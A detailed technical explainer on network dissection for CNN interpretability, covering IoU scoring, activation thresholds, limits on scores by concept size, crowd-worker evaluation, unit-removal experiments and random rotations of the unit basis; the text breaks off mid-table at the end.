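The third step places each value of the map at the centre of its receptive field in the photograph and fills in the pixels between by bilinear interpolation. Each of these pixels gets an average of the four nearest values, weighted towards the closer ones. Suppose two neighbouring conv5 positions in a row, 16 pixels apart in the photograph, have the values 10 and 2. The interpolated value then falls by 0.5 per pixel, so the mask extends 8 pixels from the peak towards its neighbour if the threshold is 6,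 and only 2 pixels if it is 9. A peak just above the threshold therefore adds little area, and the mask need not cover exactly 0.5% of the pixels.

The mask can also be off by a few pixels because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a unit may not be centred within its receptive field. This matters most for small objects. If a mask has exactly the shape of a 40×40-pixel object but sits 4 pixels too far right and 4 too low, the IoU is 0.68 instead of 1. For a 10×10 object, the same shift lowers it to 0.22.

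The results also depend slightly on the software. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the original code, processes a ResNet-18 in about 20 minutes, but it uses a different function to enlarge the maps. A unit close to the cut-off could therefore gain or lose its label.

### Intersection over union

The score of unit $k$ for concept $c$ is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

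where the bars stand for the number of pixels and $x$ runs over the images that have at least one label from the same category as $c$. The formula adds up the pixels of all these images first and divides once at the end, so an image with a large lamp counts for more than an image with a small one. With 1,197 concepts, the 256 units of conv5 require 306,432 such scores.

The score for "lamp" falls if the unit is active where there is no lamp or inactive where there is one, because either error enlarges the union. The precision calculated from the crowd workers' judgements reflected only the first kind of error.

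Suppose the images contain 1,000,000 pixels. A unit is active on 5,000 of them, lamps cover 20,000, and 2,400 pixels belong to both groups. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 2,400 = 22,600 pixels, so the IoU is 2,400/22,600, or 0.106. This unit would count as a lamp detector, although more than half of its active pixels are not on lamps and it misses 88% of the lamp pixels.

The two kinds of error combine in a simple way. If $p$ is the share of the unit's active pixels that lie on the concept, and $r$ is the share of the concept's pixels that the unit marks, then

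$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1}{1/p + 1/r - 1}$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.48 and $r$ is 0.12. A unit that is active only on cars but misses 90% of car pixels has an IoU of 0.1, so it also passes.

The lamp unit passes 0.04 with only 962 shared pixels, since 962/(25,000 − 962) is slightly more than 0.04. It would be named "lamp" even if four-fifths of its active pixels fell outside lamps.

This is nonetheless far more overlap than chance would produce. If the unit's 5,000 pixels fell at random, about 100 of them would land on lamps, for an IoU of 0.004. In general, if the unit's mask covers a share $m$ of the pixels and the concept covers a share $l$, the IoU expected by chance is

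$$\frac{ml}{m + l - ml}$$

The IoU expected by chance can't exceed $m$. With $m$ at 0.5%, the cut-off of 0.04 is at least eight times the chance level for every concept. Real images are less random than this calculation assumes, because lamps and many other things occur mainly indoors. If the lamps and the unit's active pixels were confined to the same half of the images but otherwise unrelated, the expected IoU would double to 0.008, still far below the cut-off.

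A score above the cut-off is good evidence that a unit's activity is related to the concept, but weak evidence that the concept describes most of that activity. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained.

IoU scores are often low. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, applied network dissection to the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The average IoU was 0.05, and a unit's label covered only 14% of its active pixels on average. They assigned every unit its best-matching concept, with no minimum score, so these averages probably include many units that a cut-off would have left unlabelled. The units that Bau and colleagues chose to display on their website score higher, with ten ResNet-152 units for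 houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes ranging from 0.087 to 0.293.

### Concepts that are too large or too small to match

Even a unit that responds to nothing but its concept can get a low score, because its mask has a fixed size. The intersection can't be larger than the smaller of the two masks, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(m, l)}{\max(m, l)}$$

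If $m$ is 0.5% and the concept covers 12.5% of the pixels, this ceiling is exactly 0.04, so no unit can be a detector for a concept of that size or larger. No unit can be a detector for a concept that covers 0.02% of the pixels or less either, because the concept can fill at most one twenty-fifth of the unit's mask.

The table shows what a unit needs to reach 0.04 for concepts of different sizes, assuming its mask covers 0.5% of the pixels.

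| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the unit's mask that must be on the concept | Share of the concept that the unit must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 4% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% | 4% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 4% |

The same cut-off is therefore easy to pass for some concepts and very hard for others. A unit with 30% of its active pixels on a concept passes easily if the concept covers 2% of all pixels, but fails if it covers 10%. The scores of two units are also hard to compare when their concepts differ in size. An IoU of 0.1 is the highest possible score for a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, but a mediocre one for a concept that covers 0.5%.

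This makes colours hard to match. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers 9% of the pixels on average. To match a colour of that size, a unit needs 74% of its active pixels to be on it. No unit can match a colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels.

At the other extreme, some objects appear in only ten images, the minimum for inclusion in Broden. If such an object fills a tenth of each image, it covers as many pixels as one whole image. Broden has at least 17,800 images with object labels, so the object covers less than 0.006% of their pixels, and no unit with a typical mask can match it.

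These limits assume that the unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels in the images used for the score. This is roughly right for colours because every image has colour labels. The share can differ for other categories because the threshold is set on the whole dataset, while the score uses only a subset. Broden's texture labels all come from the Describable Textures Dataset, which has 5,640 images, about 9% of Broden's total. If a unit is active only in those images, its mask covers about 5.6% of their pixels. An average texture covers 2.5% of those pixels, so the limit is 0.44 instead of the 0.20 for a 0.5% mask.

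In the 2020 version of the method, Bau and colleagues raised the share of active positions from 0.5% to 1% and kept the cut-off at 0.04. They also wrote the IoU as the probability that a random pixel lies in both masks divided by the probability that it lies in at least one, which is the same quantity with both sums divided by the total number of pixels. With the wider mask, a concept can pass only if it covers between 0.04% and 25% of the pixels. For a concept that covers 10%, a unit now needs 42% of its active pixels on the concept instead of 81%. This change, like the new vocabulary and the use of a segmentation model, is a reason not to compare label counts between the two versions.

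### Loosening the activation threshold

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the labels depend on the activation threshold. They dissected conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205 several times, varying the threshold so that between 0.25% and 4% of positions counted as active. Below 0.5%, they found fewer object labels, because the small masks missed some objects. Above 0.5%, more units had general labels such as colours and textures. For example, a unit that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses both received the label "brown".

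Zhou and colleagues conclude that the two units are also sensitive to brown in general, and that a tight threshold better reveals what is specific to each. But part of the change comes from the ceiling on the score. A large concept can't score well against a small mask, however closely the unit follows it. As the mask grows, the ceiling rises for the large concept, while for a small concept it starts to fall once the mask is larger than the concept.

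This can change the name a unit gets. In a made-up example, horses cover 1% of the pixels and brown covers 15%.

| Share of pixels in the unit's mask | Part of the mask on horses | Part of the mask on brown | IoU with "horse" | IoU with "brown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40% | 80% | 0.154 | 0.026 |
| 4% | 15% | 60% | 0.136 | 0.145 |

With the tight threshold, the unit clearly matches "horse" and fails the cut-off for "brown". With the loose threshold, its label changes to "brown", even though a smaller share of its mask is brown.

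La Rosa and colleagues also found that looser thresholds favour colours, but they dispute that the size of the mask is enough to explain it. They studied 100 units, with masks that ranged from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%, and labelled each unit with a combination of up to three concepts. They have three arguments:

- A larger mask also has more overlap with small concepts, so it should not favour large ones.
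- Colours and objects cover similar areas on average, yet colours gain from a looser threshold and objects lose.
- A range of low activations and an equally large range of high activations lead to different kinds of labels.

The first argument is weak, because once a mask has covered a small concept completely, every further pixel is an error. The second relies on averages for whole categories, which could hide a few very common colours. The third is more convincing, since a difference between masks of the same size can't be due to size. Their own explanation is that units respond to different concepts at different levels of activation.

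In untrained networks, which have not learned any concepts, the labels in every range of activation were mostly unions of colours, such as "black or blue or grey", or colours mixed with very general concepts. A colour name obtained with a loose threshold is therefore poor evidence that a unit is sensitive to that colour.

A tight threshold also leaves the unit's weaker activity out of the label, even though the network may use that activity. When La Rosa and colleagues blocked only the activations in the top 0.5%, the network changed 12.9% of its predictions. They then divided all non-zero activations into five ranges and blocked one range at a time. Blocking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, and blocking each of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. The strongest activations have a large effect for such a small share of positions, but a name based on them only partly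 describes what the unit contributes.

### Counting unique concepts

If six units in a layer all match "lamp", together they count as one unique detector. Zhou and colleagues prefer the number of unique detectors to the ratio of unique detectors to all units in the layer, because they consider it a better measure of the diversity and coverage of the concepts.

A network can have many more labelled units than unique concepts, and the two counts can rank networks differently. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba report that the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on ImageNet had 858 object detectors, which covered only 75 different objects. The same architecture trained on Places had fewer detectors (774) but covered more objects (84).

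Neither count is clearly the right one. Ten units labeled "dog" may be redundant, or they may respond to different breeds, and counting unique concepts doesn't distinguish these cases. It also includes only the concept with the highest IoU for each unit. Zhou and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both horses and dogs, which can add at most one of the two to the count.

The count also favours large layers, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose every unit in two layers has a 50% chance of matching a concept, and each of 100 concepts is equally likely. A layer with 256 units would cover about 72 of the concepts, while a layer with 2,048 units would cover practically all 100, even though its units are no easier to interpret. Zhou and colleagues also divide the count by the number of units, which reverses the bias. The smaller layer then scores 28% and the larger one 5%.

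Concepts that several units represent together may not appear in the count. Suppose a concept covers 10% of the pixels, and 20 units each mark a different 0.5%, with 60% of each mask on the concept. Each unit has an IoU of 0.03, so it gets no label. Together, their masks cover 10% of the pixels and have an IoU of 0.43 with the concept, a better match than any of the ResNet-152 units on the website. Zhou and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, which scores units one at a time.

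### Whether the cut-off changes the ranking

A cut-off other than 0.04 changes the number of detectors in every network, but Bau and colleagues say that the order of the networks remains stable. Neither the 2017 paper nor the journal version gives counts for other cut-offs.

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) provides a limited check by reproducing the dissection on two VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet. One network came from the software library TorchVision and the other from the network dissection project. The paper counts the unique concepts in two layers, first giving every unit its best concept and then applying the cut-off.

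| Layer | Network | Concepts without a cut-off | Concepts above 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv4_3 | TorchVision | 114 | 51 |
| conv4_3 | Network dissection | 118 | 47 |
| conv5_3 | TorchVision | 144 | 96 |
| conv5_3 | Network dissection | 144 | 102 |

In conv4_3, the order of the two networks depends on the cut-off. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the networks have the same design and training data and their counts are within 10% of each other. Larger differences may well be stable. For example, conv5_3 has more concepts than conv4_3 in both networks, with or without the cut-off. But a small difference between two networks at the 0.04 cut-off should be given little weight.

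The cut-off has a greater effect on the mix of concepts. In conv4_3 of the TorchVision network, there are 35 objects and 31 textures without a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.04, 10 objects and 22 textures remain, so textures go from slightly fewer than objects to about twice as many. The higher ceiling for textures may contribute, since a unit's mask can cover much more than 0.5% of the pixels in the texture images.

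## Whether a labelled unit detects its concept

Even when a unit passes the cut-off, people may disagree with its label, the unit may not distinguish images that contain the concept from those that don't, and the network may not use the unit. Researchers have tested for all three problems, and the same unit can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Whether people agree with the labels

Zhou and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge the labels given to units in the scene-trained AlexNet. A worker saw 15 images with a unit's active regions highlighted, along with a word or short phrase, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the highlighted regions. Some phrases were dissection labels, and others were descriptions people had written for the same units. The researchers shuffled the two kinds and did not tell workers which was which.

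| Layer | Units tested | Yes votes for human-written phrases | Yes votes for dissection labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The test includes only units with a human-written description that other workers had already accepted. This ensures that each dissection label can be compared with a human phrase, but it favours the human phrases, since each had already passed one vote. It also leaves out 62 units of conv5, some of which the method may have labelled wrongly. If the workers had rejected every label on those 62 units, the layer's average would be 54%. The same calculation for conv1 gives 22%.

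The labels do worst on simple patterns. In conv5, workers accepted 75% of the dissection labels on object units but only 39% on texture units, compared with 96% of the human-written phrases on texture units. Conv1 has almost only colour and texture units, which helps to explain its low score. The ceiling on the IoU probably also contributes, because it means that a unit that responds to a very common colour has to be given some other label.

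A yes vote is also a fairly weak test, because the workers saw only images that strongly activate the unit, so a label that is too broad can pass. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a unit that activates only on pets. Every image that activates it shows an animal, so "animal" looks as good a label as "pet". Testing whether images of the concept activate the unit has the opposite weakness, because the narrower labels "dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet". Of these labels, only "pet" reaches an IoU of 1.

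People's answers also depend on which images they see. Gale and colleagues used a generator to produce images that activate a unit as strongly as possible, then asked volunteers whether the images for each unit had an object, animal or place in common. Only 4.3% of the units in AlexNet's conv5 got a yes from at least 80% of the volunteers. This isn't directly comparable with the 71%, because the volunteers had to answer no if the images had only a colour or texture in common, and the study used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high share of yes votes as a fixed property of a unit.

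### Recognising the concept in other images

If a unit detects buses, its activity should separate photographs of buses from other photographs. Gale and colleagues tested this on every unit that network dissection had named "bus" in one layer of three networks. They chose buses because ImageNet has three bus classes: school bus, trolleybus and minibus. Their test set had 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so 300 of the 100,000 images showed buses. They measured each unit's precision as the share of bus images among the 100 images with the highest activation.

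| Network | Units named "bus" | IoU | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on Places365 | 7 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on Places365 | 17 | 0.04 to 0.17 | 0.00 to 0.41 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet | 25 | 0.04 to 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.58 |

None of these units reaches the 0.75 precision that the 2014 study required. In the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" had no bus among its top 100 images. Gale and colleagues conclude that calling such units object detectors is unjustified.

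The best units still do much better than chance. The VGG-16 unit with a precision of 0.45 for buses is 150 times more precise than chance, since buses make up 0.3% of the test images. Its average activation was 132 on buses and 16 on everything else. ImageNet also gives each photograph only one label, so if the unit responds to a bus in a photograph labelled "traffic light", that counts as an error. This could lower the precision somewhat, but it seems unlikely to explain values near zero.

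The IoU predicts precision in VGG-16 but not in the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet. The two VGG-16 units with an IoU of 0.15 have precisions of 0.45 and 0.53, the two with an IoU of 0.04 have precisions of 0.12 and 0.08, and the others fall in between. In GoogLeNet, the most precise unit (0.58) has an IoU of only 0.08. A score just above the cut-off is therefore poor evidence that a unit detects its concept in new photographs. A score of 0.15 is better evidence, but about half of the unit's strongest responses may still be to something else.

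A unit can also have high precision without reliably detecting its concept. The monarch butterfly unit mentioned earlier had a precision of 0.98, but its top 60 images included only 5% of the butterflies, and it did not activate at all on 72 butterfly images. With a lower threshold, the unit catches most of the butterflies, but nearly all the images above that threshold show something else. Network dissection could not have labelled this unit, because it belongs to a fully connected layer, which has no activation maps.

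### The airplane unit and the effect of rarity

The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues found in VGG-16 seems to do much better. Its IoU of 9.0% is no higher than many of the bus units' IoUs, but a threshold on its peak activation separated airplanes from ImageNet's other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane images above the threshold and the share of other images below it. Gale and colleagues used a closely related measure, informedness, which adds the two shares and subtracts one. Their butterfly unit had an informedness of 0.82, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%, higher than the airplane unit's. The comparison is rough because Gale and colleagues used only images that the network had classified correctly. But it suggests that the two groups disagree more about which measure to use for deciding whether a unit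 is a detector than about how units behave.

The measures diverge because most concepts are rare. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 images show airplanes, which is their share in ImageNet, and that the unit is wrong on 14.4% of the airplane images and 14.4% of the others. (The reported accuracy determines only the average of the two error rates, so equal rates are an assumption.) Out of 100,000 images, 200 show airplanes, and the unit responds to 171 of them. It also responds to 14,371 of the 99,800 images without airplanes, so about 99% of its responses are false positives.

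With the same error rates, the share of false alarms depends entirely on how common airplanes are.

| Share of images that show airplanes | Share of the unit's alarms that are false |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 1% | 94% |
| 0.2% | 99% |

Raising the threshold would remove many of the false alarms, but the unit would then miss more airplanes.

The unit's activity carries information about airplanes, but far too little to identify one. In the illustration, when the unit is active, the probability of an airplane rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. That increase can be useful to a network, which combines evidence from hundreds of units, but it is a weak basis for telling a person that the network "saw an airplane" whenever this unit was active.

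Gale and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit must respond to most images of the concept, and most of the images it responds to must show the concept. At the threshold in the illustration, the airplane unit meets the first condition but not the second.

A unit that separates airplanes from other objects might be responding to something that often appears with them, such as a runway. The IoU partly guards against this, because the active region has to overlap with the airplane itself. A more direct check is to erase the object and leave the rest of the scene. *LINE* (2026) describes this test on units of a ResNet-50, using an image-editing model to erase the objects. Removing the volcano or the steam train from the photographs brought the matching unit's activation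 close to zero. The editing model sometimes left the object in place or damaged the rest of the image, so the label isn't necessarily wrong when the activation does not fall.

Two units can share the label "face" and still respond quite differently to individual photographs. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, searched 36 trained networks for units that respond more to faces, bodies or scenes than to anything else. The preference held up on a second set of images, and none of 20 untrained networks had units that met the same strict criterion. But the units' relative responses to particular images varied a lot between networks and depended strongly on the images used to find the units.

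### Selective units and overall accuracy

To test the separate question of whether the network uses a unit, researchers remove the unit by forcing its output to zero.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this in three networks. One was a small network for handwritten digits, another an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and the third a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class with the index

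$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity on its preferred class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average activity on all other classes. A unit with an average of 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A unit that responds equally to all classes has a selectivity of 0.

They then removed one unit at a time and recorded how much worse the network did across all test images. In the digit network, selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage (rank correlation 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing a highly selective unit tended to do less damage. This correlation came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. DeepMind (2018), where the researchers worked, wrote that "individual neurons may be much less important than a first glance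 may suggest".

Class selectivity is different from a good match with a concept, so this result may count less against network dissection than it seems to. A unit that responds to snow could help the network recognise ski resorts, glaciers and igloos. Because it responds to several classes, its class selectivity would be modest even if "snow" were a perfect label. Morcos and colleagues note that they did not measure selectivity for features of this kind, and that their result may not extend to it.

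The other difficulty is that averaging accuracy over all classes can hide damage to a single class. With 365 classes of equal size, a network that got every image of one class wrong would lose at most 0.27 percentage points of overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, several of the network dissection researchers therefore repeated the removals on AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured the accuracy of each class separately.

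Removing any single convolutional unit from the AlexNet trained on Places lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%, and removing more selective units tended to do less damage. These results agree with those of Morcos and colleagues. However, more than half of the units in conv5 each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10% when removed. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%.

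The bed unit shows how both results can hold at once. Removing it lowers overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%. That average loss of 0.2 points across 365 classes makes a total of 73 points, and about half of it falls on two classes, youth hostels (23 points) and bedrooms (15). Removing a more selective unit tended to do more damage to the class it affected most. The same was true of units that matched a concept better, but the relationship was weaker, which makes sense if a concept such as "bed" contributes to several classes.

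The largest of 365 drops could be large partly by luck, since some class has to be the worst affected. To account for this, the researchers also removed random mixtures of units, which did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing single units did.

They also tested whether a unit's concept scores predict which class will suffer most from its removal. They trained a simple classifier on the conv5 units of three AlexNets and tested it on those of two others. It predicted the right class for 38.67% of the units, compared with 0.27% for picking one of the 365 classes at random. Scores based on class selectivity reached 38.08%, a difference of only three of the 512 test units. The concept scores were therefore not really better, but they did about as well even though they come from Broden and make no use of the scene classes.

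Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, emphasise a general weakness of removing units one at a time. If several units carry the same information, removing any one of them does little damage, even if the information is essential. Instead of removing units, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that penalises class selectivity. Reducing selectivity this way raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet by more than 2%. For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering test accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while lowering it by about 2%. Training for higher selectivity made every network worse.

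Networks can do without highly selective units if training discourages them. But an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has, and removing them could impair it even if different training would have made them unnecessary.

### Removing groups of units

Removing several units together addresses the problem of duplicate units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* reports that, in the AlexNet trained on Places, removing the five units most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28% on average. Removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

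In the VGG-16 experiment on ski resorts mentioned earlier, Bau and colleagues also removed all the units except the important ones. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts in the training images. Then, without retraining the network, they measured the effect of removing groups of units on images not used in the ranking.

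| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the middle column and 0.27% in the last. The 20 units are therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for recognising ski resorts, in this layer and for this network. The other classes rely on different units. When Bau and colleagues repeated the procedure for all 365 classes, removing a class's top 20 units reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

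This is strong evidence that classes depend on small groups of units, but weaker evidence that the units' labels are correct. The researchers chose the units by how much damage removing them caused, and looked at the labels afterwards. The top four labels (snow, mountains, houses and trees) suit ski resorts well, but a reader might have been able to explain other labels too. More convincingly, units that ranked among the top four for many classes also tended to have higher IoU scores, so the best-labelled units are often ones that the network relies on.

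A stricter test would choose units by their labels and then predict the effect of removing them. Bau and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that turns random numbers into realistic images, in this case of churches. They ranked the 512 units of one layer by their IoU with "tree" and removed the top 20. Over 10,000 generated images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed in place, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

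Conversely, forcing the 20 units with the highest IoU for "door" to a high value at one location added a door there if the location was on a building, but almost never if it was in the sky or on a tree. These units therefore contribute to drawing doors, but the rest of the network determines whether a door can appear at a given location. Removing the tree units left almost half of the tree area, so other units must also contribute to drawing trees.

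These results may not hold for classifiers. A generator's unit helps produce the image, so an overlap between the unit's activity and the trees is more likely to reflect cause and effect. A classifier's unit responds to a tree already in the image, and the network may not use that response.

### Freiesleben's objections

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben is sceptical that units represent human concepts at all. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, he sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. He argues that network dissection gives weak evidence for the first condition and none for the second.

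On the first condition, he objects that the cut-off is low and unexplained, and that even the best units shown reach an IoU of only about 0.3. The ceiling on the IoU partly counters the second objection. If a mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, an IoU of 0.3 is possible only for concepts that cover between 0.15% and 1.7% of them. So a unit with an IoU of 0.3 matches its concept better than it appears to from the score alone.

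However, the ceiling does not justify the 0.04 cut-off. Many of the bus units near it had hardly any buses among their top images, so Freiesleben's complaint still applies to units that only just pass.

He also writes that only a small fraction of ResNet's units exceed the cut-off. This is hard to reconcile with the network dissection group's count of 858 object detectors in the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet, which is 42% of that layer's 2,048 units, even without counting detectors for colours, textures and parts. The number of different concepts is small compared with the number of units, but his claim is about the number of units that exceed the cut-off.

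On the second condition, Freiesleben finds the 2018 removals of single units unconvincing because the loss for a class averages only about 8%. He expects that removing all 37 airplane units from a ResNet would only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes. His critique does not discuss the group removals of 2020, in which removing 20 of 512 units reduced recognition of a scene almost to chance. Removing a group can therefore have a far larger effect than the single-unit results would suggest.

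But they do not fully meet his condition. A scene classifier has no output for "snow", so the experiment can show that the network loses the ability to recognize ski resorts, but not that it loses the ability to recognize snow. The experiment on the church generator comes closer, because trees are visible in the generator's output and the researchers chose the units by their IoU with trees, but removing those units eliminated only about half of the trees. None of these experiments removed every unit with a given label from a classifier and then tested the classifier on the labelled object, which is what his prediction about airplanes would require.

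### Removal studies from 2024 to 2026

Several later studies chose units by what they respond to and then tested recognition of the same thing. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* reports that removing emotion-selective units lowered emotion recognition by up to 80%, with the largest losses in deep layers, while removing the same number of random units had almost no effect. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) describes a similar but smaller test on an audio network, where 26 units shared by classical music and jazz mattered more for classifying genres than random units did.

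The most specific result concerns faces. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) examines a model whose units lie on a sheet, somewhat like the surface of the brain, so that similar units form clusters. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units impaired face recognition, but suppressing units selective for bodies, scenes or objects barely affected it. Driving 15% of the face-selective units towards "face" made the model identify faces in nearly all images. Driving the clusters for bodies, scenes and objects had much weaker effects, so faces may be an unusually favourable case.

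The part of an image that a unit carries can also predict the effect of removing the unit. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) starts from a single photograph of a Birman cat and reconstructs the part of the image that each unit carries. The researchers ranked the units by how much of this reconstruction fell on the cat's tail, then removed 70% of the units in test images of other Birman cats. When they removed the units most concentrated on the tail first, the average probability of the correct class fell to 0.61, so the network was still fairly confident. The probability was 0.83 when they removed units in random order and 0.88 when they started with the least concentrated ones.

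*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in the late layers of a vision transformer, the components that drive a classification diverge from the most active ones. Some of the most active components counted against the class. If this is common in transformers, labels based on the highest activations could miss much of what determines the models' classifications.

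Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, provide the clearest case. They studied a transformer that reconstructs hidden parts of satellite radar images. These images contain speckle, a grainy noise that makes the reconstructions worse. They found 36 units that responded selectively to speckle and gave them the values they would have had on a clean image. This made the reconstructions slightly worse (a recovery of −2.5% of the lost quality). Giving 64 other units in the first layer their clean-image values recovered 44.1% on new images. These units were chosen by their estimated effect on the reconstruction.

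The selective units were hardly needed for this improvement. When Singh and Krishna corrected the 64 units but held the 36 speckle units at their noisy values, 96.5% of the gain remained. The label "speckle" was accurate, and a test of whether the units recognise speckle would have confirmed it. But the network's task was to reconstruct the scene, and a unit can respond to noise without carrying any of the detail that the noise obscures.

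## Rotating the unit basis

A layer's units are only one possible set of axes, or basis, for describing its activity. The names from network dissection would mean little if any other set of axes produced as many. Bau and colleagues therefore compared two explanations for interpretable units:

- **Interpretable directions are everywhere.** Almost any weighted mix of a layer's units responds to something that people can name, so the units are nothing special.
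- **Interpretable directions are unusual.** Training aligns concepts with individual units, so most mixes of units are harder to name than the units themselves.

The default assumption was that interpretable directions are everywhere, because of a result in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). In a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, they looked at which images, among those the network had not trained on, most activated single units and random directions, which are random weighted sums of units. In the digit network, the top images for one unit shared a diagonal straight stroke, and those for one random sum shared a loop at the lower left. The images for the sums seemed to have as much in common as those for the units, so Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in "the space, rather than the individual units". But they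 judged the images by eye and did not count how many units or sums had a recognisable theme.

### A rotation of two units

AlexNet's conv5 layer has 256 units, so it produces 256 values at each position of its feature maps. These values are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space with one axis per unit. Rotating the axes changes the points' coordinates but not the distances between them.

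Take the earlier example of a unit with value $a$ that is active on lamps and a unit with value $b$ that is active on beds. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces them with

$$r_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt2}$$

| Position shows | $a$ | $b$ | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a lamp | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| a bed | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

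The first new unit's values don't distinguish lamps from beds. The second unit's values are still highest on beds, so network dissection would label it "bed".

Units can keep their labels when only a few are mixed. Suppose several concepts each cover 1% of the pixels, and a mixed unit's mask covers 0.5%, divided equally among them. With two concepts, the unit's IoU with each is 0.2, well above the cut-off of 0.04. With eight it is 0.043, but with nine it is 0.038, so the unit gets no label. A random rotation of conv5 mixes all 256 units.

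### The experiment

Bau and colleagues rotated conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205. To get a random rotation $Q$, they filled a 256×256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and applied the Gram-Schmidt procedure. This takes each column in turn, subtracts the parts that lie along earlier columns, and scales the remainder to length 1. The resulting columns are 256 perpendicular axes, with every orientation equally likely.

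If $f(x)$ is the layer's output for image $x$, then $Qf(x)$ consists of 256 new activation maps, each a weighted sum of the original ones. Bau and colleagues dissected these maps like ordinary units, computing a new threshold and finding the best-matching concept for each.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. If interpretable directions were equally common in every basis, the rotation would have changed which concepts had a match, but not how many.

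The paper also tests partial rotations, $Q^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In two dimensions, if $Q$ turns the axes by 90 degrees, $Q^{0.5}$ turns them by 45 degrees. In 256 dimensions, $Q$ combines turns in 128 separate planes, and $Q^\alpha$ multiplies each angle by $\alpha$. For a random $Q$, the angles are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 180 degrees, so a new unit has an average weight of about $\sin(\pi\alpha)/(\pi\alpha)$ on the unit it started from.

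| $\alpha$ | Average weight on the original unit | Typical size of the weight on each other unit |
|---|---|---|
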